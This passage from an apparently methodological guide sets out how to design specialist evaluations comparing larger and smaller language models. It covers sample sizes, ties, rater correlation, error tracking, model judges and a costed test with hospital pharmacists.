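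Laban and Hayashi found the decline in both small and large models, so a small model's decline over 50 turns is evidence about size only if the larger model declines less under the same conditions. Both their study and Chen's used simulated users, whereas a real specialist might notice a wrong assumption and correct it.

### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose specialists prefer the larger model in 60% of comparisons. The number of independent comparisons needed to detect this is:

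n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the true preference of 0.6. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a preference of this size, at 80%. The result is 194 comparisons. Detecting a preference of 55 to 45 would take about 780.

These numbers exclude ties, which can be common. When Feng's physicians compared the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, they preferred Gemini in 28.5% of cases and Claude in 26.4%, so about 45% were ties. At that rate, a test would need about 350 comparisons to get 194 decisive ones.

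Comparisons by the same specialist are also not independent, since a person who likes short answers will tend to prefer the same model each time. If each specialist makes m comparisons and the correlation between them is ρ, the total must increase by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9 and the total rises from 194 to about 560. Adding specialists helps more than giving each one extra work:

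| Comparisons per specialist | Total comparisons | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 270 | about 54 |
| 20 | about 560 | about 28 |
| 50 | about 1,140 | about 23 |

At this correlation, one specialist provides at most as much information as ten independent comparisons, so the test needs at least 20 specialists, however long each works.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends estimating the preference from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments and using that estimate to calculate the full sample size. In Lee's example, a 56% preference in 50 judgments means that a test needs about 731 judgments for 90% power. But that pilot result is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter to the profession, and use the pilot to estimate the number of ties and find faults in the procedure.

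Lee also warns that failing to find a preference does not show the models are equal. If 194 independent comparisons split evenly, the true preference for either model could still be as high as about 57%.

Researchers should choose one main outcome before they begin. If they test five independent outcomes at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyses a ranking of nine models on MMLU, using Holm's method to correct for all 36 possible pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant, even with 14,042 questions. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

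### What to record

An overall preference can hide the failures that matter most, so specialists should also mark individual answers:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Errors by severity | Serious and minor errors per 100 answers, where a serious error could cause harm if a colleague acted on it |
| Confident false statements | Errors that come with no expression of doubt |
| Admissions of ignorance | How often the model says that it doesn't know, and whether it could have found the answer |
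| Recovery after correction | Extra turns from the specialist's first objection to a correct answer |

The specialists label each topic as rare or common in advance, and each measure needs separate totals for the two groups because an overall rate can hide failures on rare topics. If rare topics make up 5% of questions and have a serious error rate of 20%, and common topics have a rate of 1%, the overall rate is only about 2%.

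*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) usefully measures recovery by counting each further question, check or rejected proposal as one turn and the final correct answer as zero. In its example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the model records the opposite. The model then proposes one wrong flight after another because the user's rejections do not reveal which detail it misunderstood. Some conversations never recover, which makes an average meaningless, so researchers should report the share that recover within, say, five turns.

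A second specialist, who also doesn't know which model wrote each answer, should check every answer the first one disputes. The second specialist should also check a random sample of undisputed answers, because the first will miss some errors. If 4 of 200 sampled answers are seriously wrong, about 2% of all undisputed answers probably are too.

Simple agreement between specialists can be misleading. If two reviewers each mark 5% of answers as seriously wrong at random, they agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

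kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these reviewers agreed on 95% of the answers, kappa would be 0.47. Feng's physicians gave ratings within one step of each other on a five-point scale about 75% of the time. But kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the five qualities they judged, and 0.09 for the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify.

Ratings of general quality may need a larger panel. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. The reliability of a single expert's rating was between 0.03 and 0.26, where 1 is perfect. If it were 0.25, averaging the ratings of seven experts would raise it to 0.7. It is easier to judge whether a dose is correct, because a reviewer can look it up.

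### Separating missing facts from weak reasoning

Each model should take the test with and without the same search engine. If search closes the gap between the smaller and larger models, the smaller one was probably missing facts, but a gap that remains may mean only that the smaller model searched badly.

Long conversations can cause problems even when a model can search. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question over several messages changed what the search system retrieved, even though the question contained the same information. Researchers should therefore save every search query and the pages it returned.

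The experts can then ask the model each failed question again in a new conversation, with the correct document included. They should also repeat the question without the document, because some failures will disappear on a second attempt anyway. If the model fails both times and misapplies the document, the failure is evidence of weak reasoning.

### Using models as judges

Hundreds of hours of expert time are expensive. A language model can grade answers for almost nothing, but its ranking may differ from the experts'. Feng and colleagues gave three models the same comparisons as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the rest. On Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, scored −0.20.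 Combining the three judges did not help (−0.07). These values are rough because there were only four systems to rank.

Other studies are more favourable to LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, reports moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human raters better than one large judge did. It also cites evidence that judges prefer text that is familiar to them, which in a test of size could favour whichever model writes more like the judge. A judge may also miss a false statement about an obscure fact that it would get wrong itself.

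Asking one model judge for repeated ratings adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

A better use of model judges is to extend a smaller set of human ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having the model rate every answer and experts rate a random sample. The estimate is then:

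average model rating of all answers + average of (expert rating − model rating) in the sample

The second part corrects the judge's bias. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the experts' ratings, 65 expert ratings and 2,000 model ratings are as informative as 200 expert ratings. If they explain only 10%, the method saves almost no expert grading. In a test of long conversations, it can reduce the cost of grading, but specialists still have to hold the conversations.

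### A test with hospital pharmacists

Hospital pharmacy suits such a test because the work combines obscure facts with reasoning about individual patients, and reviewers can check many of the answers. One possible design uses a large and a small model from the same family and 32 pharmacists:

1. Each pharmacist writes down 20 problems from past cases, half on common drugs and half on rare ones, and removes anything that could identify a patient.
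2. The pharmacist works on every problem with both models, in random order, for about ten turns each. Five problems follow one another in a single conversation of 50 turns.
3. Both models have a search engine for half of the problems. In each conversation, the pharmacist proposes one change and then withdraws it.
4. After each problem, the pharmacist marks any errors and chooses the model that was more useful, or declares a tie.
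5. Two other pharmacists check the disputed answers and a random sample of the rest, and a third decides where they disagree.

This produces 640 comparisons. If a quarter are ties, 480 remain, or 15 per pharmacist. If judgments by the same pharmacist have a correlation of 0.1, those 480 provide as much information as 200 independent comparisons, just above the 194 needed to detect a preference of 60 to 40.

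The test also produces 6,400 answers from each model. That is enough to distinguish a 2% rate of serious errors from a 4% rate, as long as the correlation between errors seen by the same pharmacist is no higher than about 0.02. The test can reliably detect the effect of search only if search shifts the preference by at least roughly 16 points. A team mainly interested in the effect of search would need more pharmacists.

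At two minutes a turn, each pharmacist would work about 13 hours, and the whole group about 430. Checking 900 answers at five minutes each would add 75 hours for each reviewer. With two reviewers and an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the total would be about $58,000, not including the cost of running the models and settling disagreements.
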